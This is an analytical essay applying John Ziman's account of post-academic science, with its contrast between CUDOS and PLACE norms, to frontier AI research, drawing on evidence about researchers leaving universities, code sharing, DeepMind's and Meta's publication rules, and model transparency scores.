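# John Ziman's post-academic science and frontier AI research

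## Ziman's account of how science changed

Post-academic science is John Ziman's name for research that mixes the customs of universities with those of company laboratories. Ziman (1925–2005) grew up in New Zealand, became professor of theoretical physics at the University of Bristol in 1964, and left physics in 1982 to study science as a social institution. *Real Science* (2000), his fullest statement of the idea, describes academic science as a culture whose members win jobs and esteem by making their findings public, and argues that a different research culture was permanently replacing it. Ziman was thinking mostly of universities, especially British ones. But who chooses the research and who gets to read it are also open questions in artificial intelligence, where companies now do much of the leading work.

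### Merton's norms and CUDOS

Ziman started from a 1942 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Nobody runs academic science as a whole. As Ziman points out in his chapter *Rules and norms* (1984), it has no charter or official rulebook and is only a community of individuals with permanent posts. Merton argued that this loose arrangement holds together because scientists keep one another to an unwritten ethos. His 1942 paper has four norms. Ziman's version also includes originality, and the initials of its five norms spell CUDOS: communalism, universalism, disinterestedness, originality and scepticism.

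Disinterestedness is the easiest of these norms to misread. In *Disinterestedness and objectivity* (2000), Ziman accepts that nobody can rid their mind of interests. He says that academic science aims instead at "consensual objectivity", in which many people with different interests work over the same claim in public until what survives no longer reflects any one person's interests. The physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson described the incentive behind this in his review of *Real Science*, *Snowballing, but still very much in control* (2000). He wrote that real scientists are neither especially disinterested nor especially sceptical, but that publications, tenure and honours go to those who produce original work that others can confirm. The norms therefore depend on one another, since sceptics cannot examine work that a researcher does not publish.

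Ziman knew that most sociologists had given up on Merton's norms by the time he took them up again. His essay *A higher degree of ethics in science?* (1998, reposted in 2010) calls Merton's analysis "highly idealized" but defends it as the best available explanation of how peer review, citation and credit for priority fit together to produce scientific knowledge.

### PLACE, and what it describes

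Industrial science draws on the same body of knowledge as academic science but follows different rules, which employers enforce openly, whereas academics rely on tacit custom. Ziman summed up the industrial rules in a second acronym, PLACE: proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. *Post-Academic Science*, a blog post that reprints long extracts from *Real Science*, includes Ziman's joke that good industrial science earns you PLACE rather than CUDOS.

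| Academic science (CUDOS) | What the norm does for reliability | Industrial science (PLACE) |
|---|---|---|
| Communalism: scientists share results widely and quickly | Others can check a result and build on it | Proprietary: the employer owns the results and may keep them private |
| Universalism: a claim stands apart from the status of whoever makes it | Rank cannot protect an error | Local: the work aims at particular technical problems, not general understanding |
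| Disinterestedness: scientists keep personal and corporate interests out of their results | Bias has less chance of passing as fact | Authoritarian: researchers act under managers |
| Originality: work must add something new | Researchers keep trying fresh ideas instead of repeating safe ones | Commissioned: research serves a practical goal that someone else has set |
| Scepticism: a claim must survive systematic doubt | Critics catch mistakes before others rely on them | Expert: the employer wants a problem-solver, not personal creativity |

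The first row is the closest match, because other people either may read the findings or may not. The lower rows match less closely. Ziman contrasts "expert" with creativity, which makes it sound more like the opposite of originality than of scepticism, and a researcher can work under a manager and still be disinterested about the result.

PLACE describes industrial science. Post-academic science is a hybrid in which PLACE drives university research as much as CUDOS does, as the philosopher Andrew Aberdein put it in a 2003 review of *Real Science*. Ziman chose the word "post-academic" to show that the new culture outwardly keeps many academic practices and is still partly based in universities. For example, a university group that publishes in journals but depends on a company contract for funding and clears its manuscripts with the sponsor is doing post-academic science, while a chemist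 whose findings never leave the company's files is doing industrial science.

### Why science changed

Ziman liked to illustrate how science had changed with the history of a single office, which Vara (2006) retells in *An insider's view on science and society. Re-reading John Ziman*. In 1954 Nevill Mott ran the Bristol physics department from a dark, panelled room, with a security and freedom that Ziman compared to those of an eighteenth-century nobleman. Ziman took over as head in 1975 and found the position much the same. Twenty years later John Enderby had the room, and the university expected him to behave like "a middle manager in an industrial firm", reporting upwards and competing with other professors for grant income.

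In his 1983 Bernal Lecture, Ziman called the change the "collectivization" of science. Scientists had lost much of their personal say over what to study, even in universities, and pressure for efficiency and public accountability was pushing research towards useful ends from the top down. His chapter *Collectivized science* (1984) compared this idea with another account of the change. Some observers, following Jerome Ravetz, spoke of the industrialisation of science, which implied that industry's way of working had replaced the academic one. Ziman thought the evidence pointed to a new form in which the academic and industrial modes were "intermingled". He also attributed some of the change to science itself, not only to outsiders.

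The changes that science brought on itself came largely from its equipment. Young scientists once assumed they could build their own with little more than a machine shop. Now, Anderson observed, they ask for millions of dollars in set-up funds, or join collaborations where they may feel hardly more independent than workers on an assembly line. Costly instruments have to serve many users, so scientists work in teams that need managing. Teams also blur responsibility. Ziman asked which ethical code should govern a temporary team with members from both academia and industry, and had no ready answer.

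Science had grown steadily for centuries, but from the 1970s governments stopped paying for further growth, and this was the outside cause of the change. In *Real science is excellent science*, the sociologist Helga Nowotny (2006), who knew Ziman and argued with him in print, traces post-academic science back to this levelling-off, which Ziman called the "steady state". In Britain the cuts began as an emergency measure and became normal. Researchers then had to compete for project grants. The demand for usefulness entered through their proposals, which had to promise specific results, including economic and social ones, to funding bodies whose members were often not scientists. In *Real Science*, Ziman describes a "norm of utility" throughout the research culture and complains, in a passage reprinted in *Post-Academic Science*, that "[d]iscoveries are evaluated commercially before they have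 been validated scientifically."

*Prometheus Bound* (1994) combined these causes into a single argument about the contest between CUDOS and PLACE for control of academic research. The term "postacademic science" reached a wider audience in the summer of 1995, when Ziman gave the Royal Society's Medawar Lecture. According to Times Higher Education's report, *Science 'losing its cutting edge'* (1995), he announced that this new kind of science was emerging, and his central point was that funding bodies now chose the problems, rather than individuals or even teams. Ziman allowed that the result might be better and more relevant science, but a few wild conjectures, which are occasionally revolutionary, would never be pursued. The article *Post-Academic Science* followed in 1996, and *Real Science* (2000) included a chapter on what had become of each norm.

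In a hostile review of *Prometheus Bound* that Vara quotes, James Sang objected that Ziman never said why public funding had stopped growing, when the obvious candidate was the free-market politics of the Thatcher years. The complaint is fair, because Ziman described the effects of scarce funding on laboratories very well but said much less about who had decided to limit it.

### The whole truth

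Most people learn about science from experts, and Ziman worried about what those experts leave out. In *Real Science*, he wrote that post-academic scientists can usually be trusted to tell "nothing but the truth" about things they know, but are not bound to tell "the whole truth". An employer, client or patron often prevents them from revealing a discovery, or voicing a doubt, that would change how the rest of their testimony sounds. The extracts in *Post-Academic Science* include the statement that "the meaning of what is said is secretly undermined by what is not said."

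Suppose a chemical company's toxicologist tells an inquiry that three studies of a solvent found no harm. All three are sound, but a fourth study did find harm, and the toxicologist's contract forbids disclosing it. Everything the inquiry has heard is true, and it could re-examine the three studies for years without finding the problem. The people who check published work are still doing their job, but communalism has broken down, so they don't know the fourth study exists and can't check it.

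Ziman's view of post-academic science is less gloomy than its reputation. Towards the end of *Real Science*, in a passage that Vara quotes, he says that the public has "just as good grounds as we ever did" for believing or doubting what science says about the world, because post-academic scientists still test their theories and remain wary of one another's claims. Anderson picked out a similar line, in which Ziman calls the direct effects of social interests on knowledge "so weak and self-cancelling" that they mostly vanish in the noise. But interests cancel only when they pull in different directions, as when one company's scientists would gladly expose the faults in a rival's product. This doesn't happen if everyone who holds the data has the same reason to keep quiet about it.

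By 2002 Ziman sounded more alarmed. He argued that people can trust scientific knowledge only if its producers keep it apart from material interests. He gave his reasons in a lecture in Salamanca that October, published in Spanish as *Ciencia y sociedad civil*. Courts, governments and journalists call on scientists as witnesses and advisers, and many disputes end only because all sides accept that the expert has no great stake in the answer. Charities and campaign groups have far fewer resources than companies and states, so they rely on independent academics for technical knowledge. Research must be public and disinterested to serve these purposes, but research used as somebody's instrument is typically private and partisan, and Ziman said that no activity can logically be both.

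That last step needs more support, because a laboratory can publish one result and withhold the next, as the hybrid in Ziman's own earlier writing does. He needed only the weaker claim that outsiders have reason to discount the results a laboratory releases if they cannot tell which ones it has withheld. Ziman made roughly this point in a short paper the same year. In a passage quoted in Moriarty's *Reclaiming academia from post-academia* (2008), he wrote that disinterested science rests on "a tacit ethos of mutual trust", and that forcing it to coexist with instrumental research was destroying that ethos. In the Salamanca lecture, he named some of the symptoms, including hidden data and censorship by sponsors. He said that research was still freer of systematic corruption than most professions, but that the unwritten understandings that had kept it so were disappearing. He dismissed any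 return to purely academic science as fantasy and admitted that he did not know what to do.

### Objections

*The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), which Nowotny wrote with Michael Gibbons and four others, gave the rival account its name, "Mode 2". In Mode 2, research problems arise "in the context of application", and shifting groups from universities, companies and public bodies form to work on them. In traditional research, which the book calls "Mode 1", the problems come from the disciplines. Ziman thought Mode 2 and post-academic science were closely related, but he drew a harsher conclusion. He described Mode 2 as an activity in which "socio-economic power is the final authority".

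Nowotny replied that this was clearly not her group's view. They saw mass higher education and new communications spreading knowledge production across many sites, and they attributed the change more to democratisation and demands for accountability throughout society than to tight budgets. Science would stay reliable because people judge it by whether it works, but it now also had to be "socially robust", meaning able to withstand public challenge. She cited the new European Research Council, of which she was vice-president, as a sign of health because it would fund curiosity-driven work on the basis of scientific excellence alone.

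The two sides are closer on reliability than the exchange suggests, since Ziman also thought that published findings remained sound. They disagree about whether the ethos can survive without protection. Nowotny's case that it can is weak. She acknowledges that her group took its survival "simply for granted", and the fact that governments had to create a research council to support the ethos is at least as good evidence that it needs protection. Judging science by whether it works doesn't help the inquiry with the solvent either, because all three studies pass that test.

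Other critics questioned the evidence. Aberdein remarked that sociologists and historians might regret the lack of case studies in *Real Science*, which reports what Ziman had learned as a scientist and administrator. Ziman's answer, given as early as 1968, was that the sociology of science often lacked "the authenticity of personal witness". He had also done some fieldwork. Vara describes a project of the early 1980s in which Ziman and Ray Beverton met more than a hundred mid-career researchers from 15 institutions, both industrial and academic, and recorded some 50 hours of conversation. But those conversations were about careers and how scientists change specialism, and included little about secrecy. For its central claim, that sponsors keep scientists from telling the whole truth, *Real Science* offers an insider's judgement and little that another researcher could check. Anderson, another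 insider, agreed that the post-academic mode was "firmly in place" in physics, but thought Ziman had missed the most visible change, the decay of peer review.

Advocates of the entrepreneurial university had claimed that when academics go into business, the norms of science adjust and a new ethos forms. This claim treats norms as rhetoric that scientists reshape as it suits them. Knuuttila, in *Contradictions of Commercialization* (2012), tested it on an academic language-technology group that was commercialising its research, and found no support for the conclusion that scientists can remake the norms at will. The finding is a problem for anyone who expects commerce to dissolve the academic ethos immediately. It is less of a problem for Ziman, who had always treated the norms as real constraints, against the sociologists who thought them a myth, and who described a hybrid in which the old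 norms persist and conflict with the new ones. However, the study covers a single group, and we don't know how long its norms would have held out under commercial pressure.

Some scientists welcomed the change. Three of Moriarty's colleagues had hailed nanoscience as the first full embodiment of post-academic science and thought it "morally bankrupt" to separate pure research from applied. Moriarty replied partly that universities get little in return for the openness they give up. He cites the economist Richard Nelson, who found that the patenting drive in American universities after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 had done little to increase either technology or net income.

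### What the account predicts for AI

Ziman's account leads to three expectations about AI research. The first is that company involvement pulls academic work towards industrial practice. If so, academics who write papers with a company, or depend on its money or computers, will share less of what they make and work more often on the company's problems than colleagues without such ties. If they share as much as those colleagues, Ziman was wrong about this. A difference would not quite prove him right, because companies may seek out academics who already work this way.

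Publication should also become selective. Companies may still publish many papers, but their interests will decide which findings come out and when. Evidence for this has to come from the companies' own rules and from people who have worked under them, because a count of published papers leaves out the findings that were withheld.

The third expectation is that what company scientists tell the public as experts will be true but incomplete. If they regularly told outright falsehoods, that would count against Ziman as much as if they regularly volunteered findings that embarrass their employers.

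One part of Ziman's account fits AI badly. His universities turned to industry because public money had stopped growing, whereas frontier AI, the most capable general models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developed inside firms with money to spend. In his terms these firms do industrial science, so any hybrid has to form from the industrial side, as they hire academics and adopt academic habits such as publishing. There are precedents. Anderson mentions older industrial laboratories whose scientists worked in the academic mode, and notes that joint teams from universities and companies were replacing them. Sang's complaint matters again here. If scarcity drove the change, there is no reason to expect it in a field with abundant investment, but if the cause was dependence on whoever pays for the equipment, AI researchers are at least as exposed as Enderby was.

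## Counts of papers, shared code and researchers

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, universities built one, and the two worked together on five, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps by hand, which includes only models that Epoch considers advanced, historically important or widely cited. But among AI publications from 2024 whose authors' employers are known, 68.1% came from universities and 11.5% from companies.

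Companies are also credited with fewer of the most-cited AI publications, down from 19 of the top 100 for 2022 to six for 2024. The six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners, because Google appears on seven of the 2024 papers. Some of the decline may therefore be a shift to joint work, where Ziman's account predicts that academics will share less and work more on companies' problems.

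### Researchers who move to companies

Industry's share of AI researchers has grown much more than its share of AI papers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Industry's share of these researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. These shares imply that a researcher in industry wrote about two-fifths as many papers as an academic in 2001, and little more than a fifth as many in 2019. This calculation is rough because joint papers could be credited to either side.

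A falling average could just mean that companies were hiring people who seldom publish. To check, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one university to another, so that everyone in the comparison had changed jobs. Before the move, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. Three years after it, those who went into industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who stayed in universities, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish any. They also obtained more than six times as many patents.

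A patent is a public document, so a researcher who patents a method instead of writing a paper about it has not kept it secret, although the employer controls who may use it. In Ziman's terms, the results show a turn towards proprietary research, but they don't show how much of the missing work went into company files and how much was never done.

They are also weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. "Industry" here covers every employer, including hospitals, outside higher education and some training schools, and all the job moves in the comparison took place by 2018, well before ChatGPT.

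Ziman's account left open whether scarce money or dependence on other people's equipment does more to change AI research. The study suggests that both matter, since money seems to be abundant in companies but not in universities. The top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after inflation, while the top 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000. Average academic pay in the field fell in real terms, partly because the number of doctoral students and part-time teachers grew. Akcigit and colleagues also cite the cost of data, chips and large computing clusters, which few universities can afford. Among researchers under 40, moves to large, long-established firms became markedly more common after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while moves to other firms stayed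 flat.

However, companies recruit selectively, so the people who stop publishing are often those whose papers other researchers most wanted to read. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

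### What changes when academics write with companies

The closest test of Ziman's prediction is *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), which examines whether academics in AI were adopting industry's habits. Houssard frames the question through Merton's norms and Mode 2, not through Ziman, but the comparison tests Ziman's prediction just as well. The study covers 9,253 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked AI papers to their software, in four areas: computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems. Houssard sorted the teams by their members' employers, counting non-profit and government researchers as academic, and then looked at what became of each paper and its code.

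| | Academic only | Mixed | Company only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 79.5% | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| "Fully published" | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average wait from preprint to publication | 1.0 year | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower, close to company teams | Narrower |
| Citations after two years | More than company teams | Most | Fewest |
| Popularity of the code on GitHub | Lowest | High | High |

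The results on topics support Ziman. Houssard measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is high when papers are spread evenly over many topics and low when they are concentrated in a few. Because a larger group would cover more topics, Houssard drew equal-sized random samples from each group a thousand times and averaged the results. Academic papers were more varied in all four areas. Houssard also measured how unusual each paper's combination of topics was, compared with a version of the data in which the links between topics were shuffled. Papers with at least one company author had more conventional combinations. Mixed teams resembled company teams more than academic ones in their topics and in how long they took to publish. In Ziman's terms, their work looks more commissioned and less original.

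It's harder to tell who chooses the research problem. A company author may bring the company's problem to the team, or the company may look for academics who were already working on it. Houssard compares different teams at one point in time, not the same academics before and after they take on a company partner, so the data fit either explanation.

The publication figures have a serious weakness, although they look like even stronger support. Houssard never defines "fully published", refers mostly to journals, and takes publication records from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, without explaining how conference papers are treated. This is a major omission in AI, where the most prestigious outlets are conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. A paper that appeared at one of them could count as unpublished if its catalogue entry still pointed to the preprint. That might explain why fewer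 than a quarter of even the academic papers qualify. It could also exaggerate the gap between the groups, since company authors concentrate on a small number of high-impact venues. The company figure is also fragile because 4.7% of the company-only papers is only about 22 papers.

Most of the papers counted as "not fully published" were on a public preprint server, where anyone could read them. They had skipped, or not yet finished, the formal review that gives an academic a line on a CV. Houssard's explanation is that academics must publish to keep their careers going, whereas company researchers can choose a few prestigious venues and ignore the rest. This fits Ziman's view that academic scientists exchange findings for standing, since people whose pay and promotion come from an employer have less need of that exchange. However, this is evidence about the reward system, and it reveals very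 little about whether companies withhold findings.

The sample cannot settle the other half of the prediction, about sharing, because every paper in it came with code. Among these papers, company repositories more often had documentation, worked examples and images, and they combined more programming languages. Mixed teams made more use of CUDA, a language for running programs on Nvidia's chips, which Houssard connects to the costly hardware that companies can provide. Maintenance hardly differed, and academics were sometimes quicker to answer users' questions. Houssard concludes that academics still treat code as supplementary material to the paper, while companies want other people to build on theirs.

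So company scientists can share generously when it serves the company. A firm that wants outside programmers to adopt its tools has good reason to document them well, which the "proprietary" in PLACE doesn't obviously account for. But such sharing doesn't refute Ziman, since the employer still decides what to release.

Mixed teams did well with both audiences, which helps explain why academics join them. Houssard borrows the term "asymmetrical convergence" for this arrangement, in which academics gain resources and attention in exchange for some control over topics and publishing, and industry gets most of the benefit. Purely academic teams, still four-fifths of the sample, kept their own habits. Houssard therefore rejects the idea that Mode 2 has taken over AI. This result also fits poorly with a version of Ziman's thesis in which the whole academic culture changes, but it fits the narrower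 claim that the change comes through company ties.

### Papers have become more open

Published AI papers have become much more open over the past decade, the opposite of what we would expect if company influence were closing down AI research in general. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked the method against papers that people had labelled by hand. They looked for seven things that help an outsider repeat an experiment, including the code, data, hardware and settings. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

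A paper counts as having "open data" if it uses a public dataset, even if its authors released nothing of their own, and 68% of papers already met this condition in 2014. Code is the better measure of what researchers give away, and the share of papers offering it also rose, from 13% to 69%.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose findings others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They applied success rates from an earlier study to each year's papers rather than rerunning any experiments. In that study, researchers had reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data, and five of 15 with open data alone. The growth in sharing is well established, but the reproducibility estimate covers more than 50,000 papers on the basis of 22 attempts and is closer to an informed guess.

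Code sharing was already rising by about four percentage points a year when conferences, starting with NeurIPS, began asking authors to complete reproducibility checklists in 2019. Researchers were changing their habits before there was a written rule, which is how Merton and Ziman thought communalism worked. This is hard to reconcile with a general decay of the academic ethos, at least among people who publish at conferences.

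Conference papers are now likely to come with code, but developers have become less likely to release the code for leading models, including the systems that most people use. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code fully open for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had unreleased code. For several of their largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the number of parameters (the values that a model learns), the size of the training dataset or how long training took.

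### Why published papers cannot reveal what is missing

The share of papers with code can rise while laboratories publish less of their research, because it counts only published papers. Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 projects in a year, publishes 80 and releases code for 20 of those. Ten years later it again finishes 100 projects, but publishes only 30 and releases code for 24. The share of its papers with code has risen from 25% to 80%, while the number of unpublished projects has risen from 20 to 70. The share can rise even if no one releases more code, as long as the papers that stop appearing are mostly ones that would have come without it.

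Conference data are especially prone to this problem. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) notes that some important AI companies do not publish directly at AI conferences. A change in what those companies disclose may therefore not affect the conference figures.

From the careers of 150,000 computer scientists, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and about 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science. Such an estimate requires comparing what people published after moving with what they would probably have published otherwise. The difference includes both results that companies kept private and papers that researchers never wrote because they were busy building products.

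An outsider could separate the two only by knowing what research the company had finished, which only the company knows. Even with a complete list, a count would weight every paper equally, so a withheld result as important as the fourth solvent study would add only one to the total.

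## Company publication rules and insiders' accounts

Some company scientists have told reporters what their employers keep from publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times described new publication rules at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

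### What DeepMind's scientists reported

The scientists said the company now vetted papers more strictly, and *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that authors needed several approvals. Some papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had to wait six months because the company considered them strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says managers stopped papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, or compared it unfavourably with competitors. They also stopped some papers on flaws in other companies' systems because publishing them might look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

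DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

All these articles are based on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence. Seven people's accounts are enough to establish that a rule exists, especially when the company acknowledges that its policy has changed. But the accounts don't show how many papers DeepMind stopped, and because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to check whether they were describing the same cases. Some scientists had left over the policy, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented colleagues.

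We know more about the motive. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, said on the record in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He thought this was a shame but understandable. His statement is good evidence for the purpose of the embargo but weaker evidence about the blocked comparisons, since a company can keep a useful technique from competitors without hiding its own product's weaknesses.

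Most of the changes fit PLACE, Ziman's description of industrial science. The embargo makes findings proprietary, though only for half a year, and the extra approvals are authoritarian because managers decide what researchers can publish. ITdaily reports that teams working on Gemini products get more resources than research teams, which makes the work more commissioned and more local. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google", which is close to what Ziman meant by "expert".

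Withholding an unflattering comparison fits the five terms less well. Google can do it because it owns the results, but none of the terms describes its purpose of protecting a reputation. It is more like the case of the fourth solvent study, whose absence changes the meaning of the other three. The reported block on papers about rivals' flaws is an equally serious problem for Ziman's argument that interests largely cancel out. If companies hold back such papers to avoid seeming hostile, competition does much less to correct the record.

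### From the transformer to the embargo

Google behaved very differently in 2017, when eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Most earlier language models processed a text one word after another. During training, a transformer calculates how much each word should influence the interpretation of the others, and it processes all the words at once, so engineers can spread the work over many chips. Anyone could read how to build one, and a year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) model.

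Under the 2025 rules, DeepMind would almost certainly treat such a paper as strategic. A six-month embargo might not have changed much, since it would have moved publication from June to December 2017, still half a year before OpenAI's model. Refusing to publish could have mattered far more. The number of blocked papers is therefore more important than the length of the delay, but nobody outside Google knows that number.

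Google does not appear to have relaxed the rules since. Nolan's August 2026 article mentions no reversal and cites researchers at the data company Zeki, who think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. According to Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The rules can't fully explain the drop, because staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public.

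Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind that month. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over, reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that this was a loss of independence, while a Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

### Meta's research unit

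Meta's Fundamental AI Research unit, FAIR, operated like a university laboratory and shared its work widely, according to Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta’s AI teams*. In the autumn of 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, citing two people familiar with the matter, that FAIR's research would have to pass an additional review before publication. A Meta spokesperson responded, in a statement quoted in heise online's *FAIR*, that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since a review can delay or change a paper without preventing its publication.

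That October, Meta cut roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in its AI division. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reports that the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared TBD Lab, a new unit that was still hiring. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He was arguing for efficiency, not secrecy. Readers cannot tell from the total how much research FAIR lost.

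Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) presents the FAIR cuts and DeepMind's embargo as signs of a corporate retreat from open science. The institute's directors wrote it to argue for university research, so they had an interest in this reading. It also conflates limits on what scientists may say about work they have done, such as an embargo, with limits on what work they do, such as job cuts. The job cuts are closer to what Ziman saw in British universities, where funding bodies chose the problems.

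Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 was closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. But in a November 2026 press release, Meta calls open science critical to medical research and says it has expanded its academic partnerships, which give researchers funding and access to its models. These partnerships, which use Meta's open models, fit Ziman's description of post-academic science.

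### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies than the insiders' accounts do. It uses 100 questions to score what each company tells the public about its main AI model, with one point for each question the company answers in enough detail. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The questions cover the data, computing power and other inputs used to build the model, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

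*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, gave companies an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, although Google had published the transformer's architecture in full in 2017.

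The average fell partly because the method changed. For 2025 the index team rewrote the questions and set a higher standard for several of them. It also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, compared with 74% in 2024, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

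However, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

A low score is good evidence that a company has kept quiet about the subjects on the list, but it doesn't show why. The index also gives little information about how companies treat research findings. Google could answer all 100 questions and still stop a paper that compares Gemini unfavourably with a competitor. A high score does not necessarily reflect an academic ethos. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses and may disclose more because their customers want to know what they are buying.

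### Secrecy to prevent misuse

Companies sometimes withhold research because publishing it could help someone do harm. This motive is not part of PLACE, but it is unusually strong in AI. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, compares an AI researcher's code to a biologist's lab notebook, which colleagues need to repeat an experiment. But AI code, together with a trained model, is also a working machine, so sharing it helps fraudsters as readily as it helps sceptical colleagues.

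The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive text, so it released a small version first and larger ones in stages, ending with the full model that November. Shevlane studied this episode and two later ones, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Staged release depended on coordination with other researchers, and some of them, including an undergraduate, set out to reproduce GPT-2. Shevlane concludes that the existing customs of science provide little secure support for such restrictions.

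GPT-2 is a fairly clear case of caution about misuse, because OpenAI gave its reasons at the start, had no commercial product to protect and released even the largest version of the model within nine months. Its successor, GPT-3, is a less clear case, because OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and offered access through an online platform, which allowed it both to watch for misuse and to charge users.

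Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that work out good practice together, has collected ways to publish risky research more carefully. Researchers might release it in stages, commit to a date in advance or share it first with people they trust. The group also foresaw that a company might use a strict policy "to protect intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility".

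An outsider can best judge a rule's motive by what the rule covers. A rule meant to prevent misuse should apply to papers according to the harm they could do, no matter whose product they describe. The rules DeepMind's scientists described applied to papers with commercial value, and learning that Gemini performed worse than a competitor doesn't help a criminal. Papers on flaws in rivals' systems are a harder case because attackers could exploit the flaws. But stopping a paper to avoid looking hostile is different from coordinated disclosure, the custom computer-security researchers already use for this risk, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker before telling the public.

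A delay is harder to interpret, because a company could use six months to prepare safeguards or to get a product out first. It would help to know who saw the paper in the meantime, since a company worried about misuse has reason to consult outside specialists, while one worried about competitors would rather show it to nobody. Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts who would sign non-disclosure agreements and advise on difficult cases. Such a panel could also publish the number of papers a company had held back and the reasons for each decision, without revealing the papers' contents. Outsiders can't get that number from insiders' accounts or counts of published papers.

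### Whether knowledge leaks anyway

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI’s Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn’t Hold* argues that the norms of AI research systematically undermine any company's ability to hoard knowledge for long. Its main example is the transformer. Google made the breakthrough, published it and soon faced many competitors building on the same idea. If the argument is right, company secrecy matters less, and communalism survives inside companies because their managers cannot suppress it.

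But the fact that Google published the transformer doesn't show that it had to. The embargo suggests that managers can override the custom of publishing when enough money is at stake.

Knowledge can also leave a company when its researchers change jobs. Staff at leading laboratories often tell Albergotti that researchers move between employers so quickly that their work might as well be public. Zeki's figures partly support this. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Hassabis disagrees with the staff and considers the retreat from open research one of the things slowing AI down, though he did not estimate the size of the effect.

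Models that anyone can download are the best evidence that a lead doesn't last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, less than the length of DeepMind's embargo. By the time an embargoed paper comes out, competitors may well have matched the performance it describes, whether they learned the method from a former employee, worked it out themselves or found a different one.

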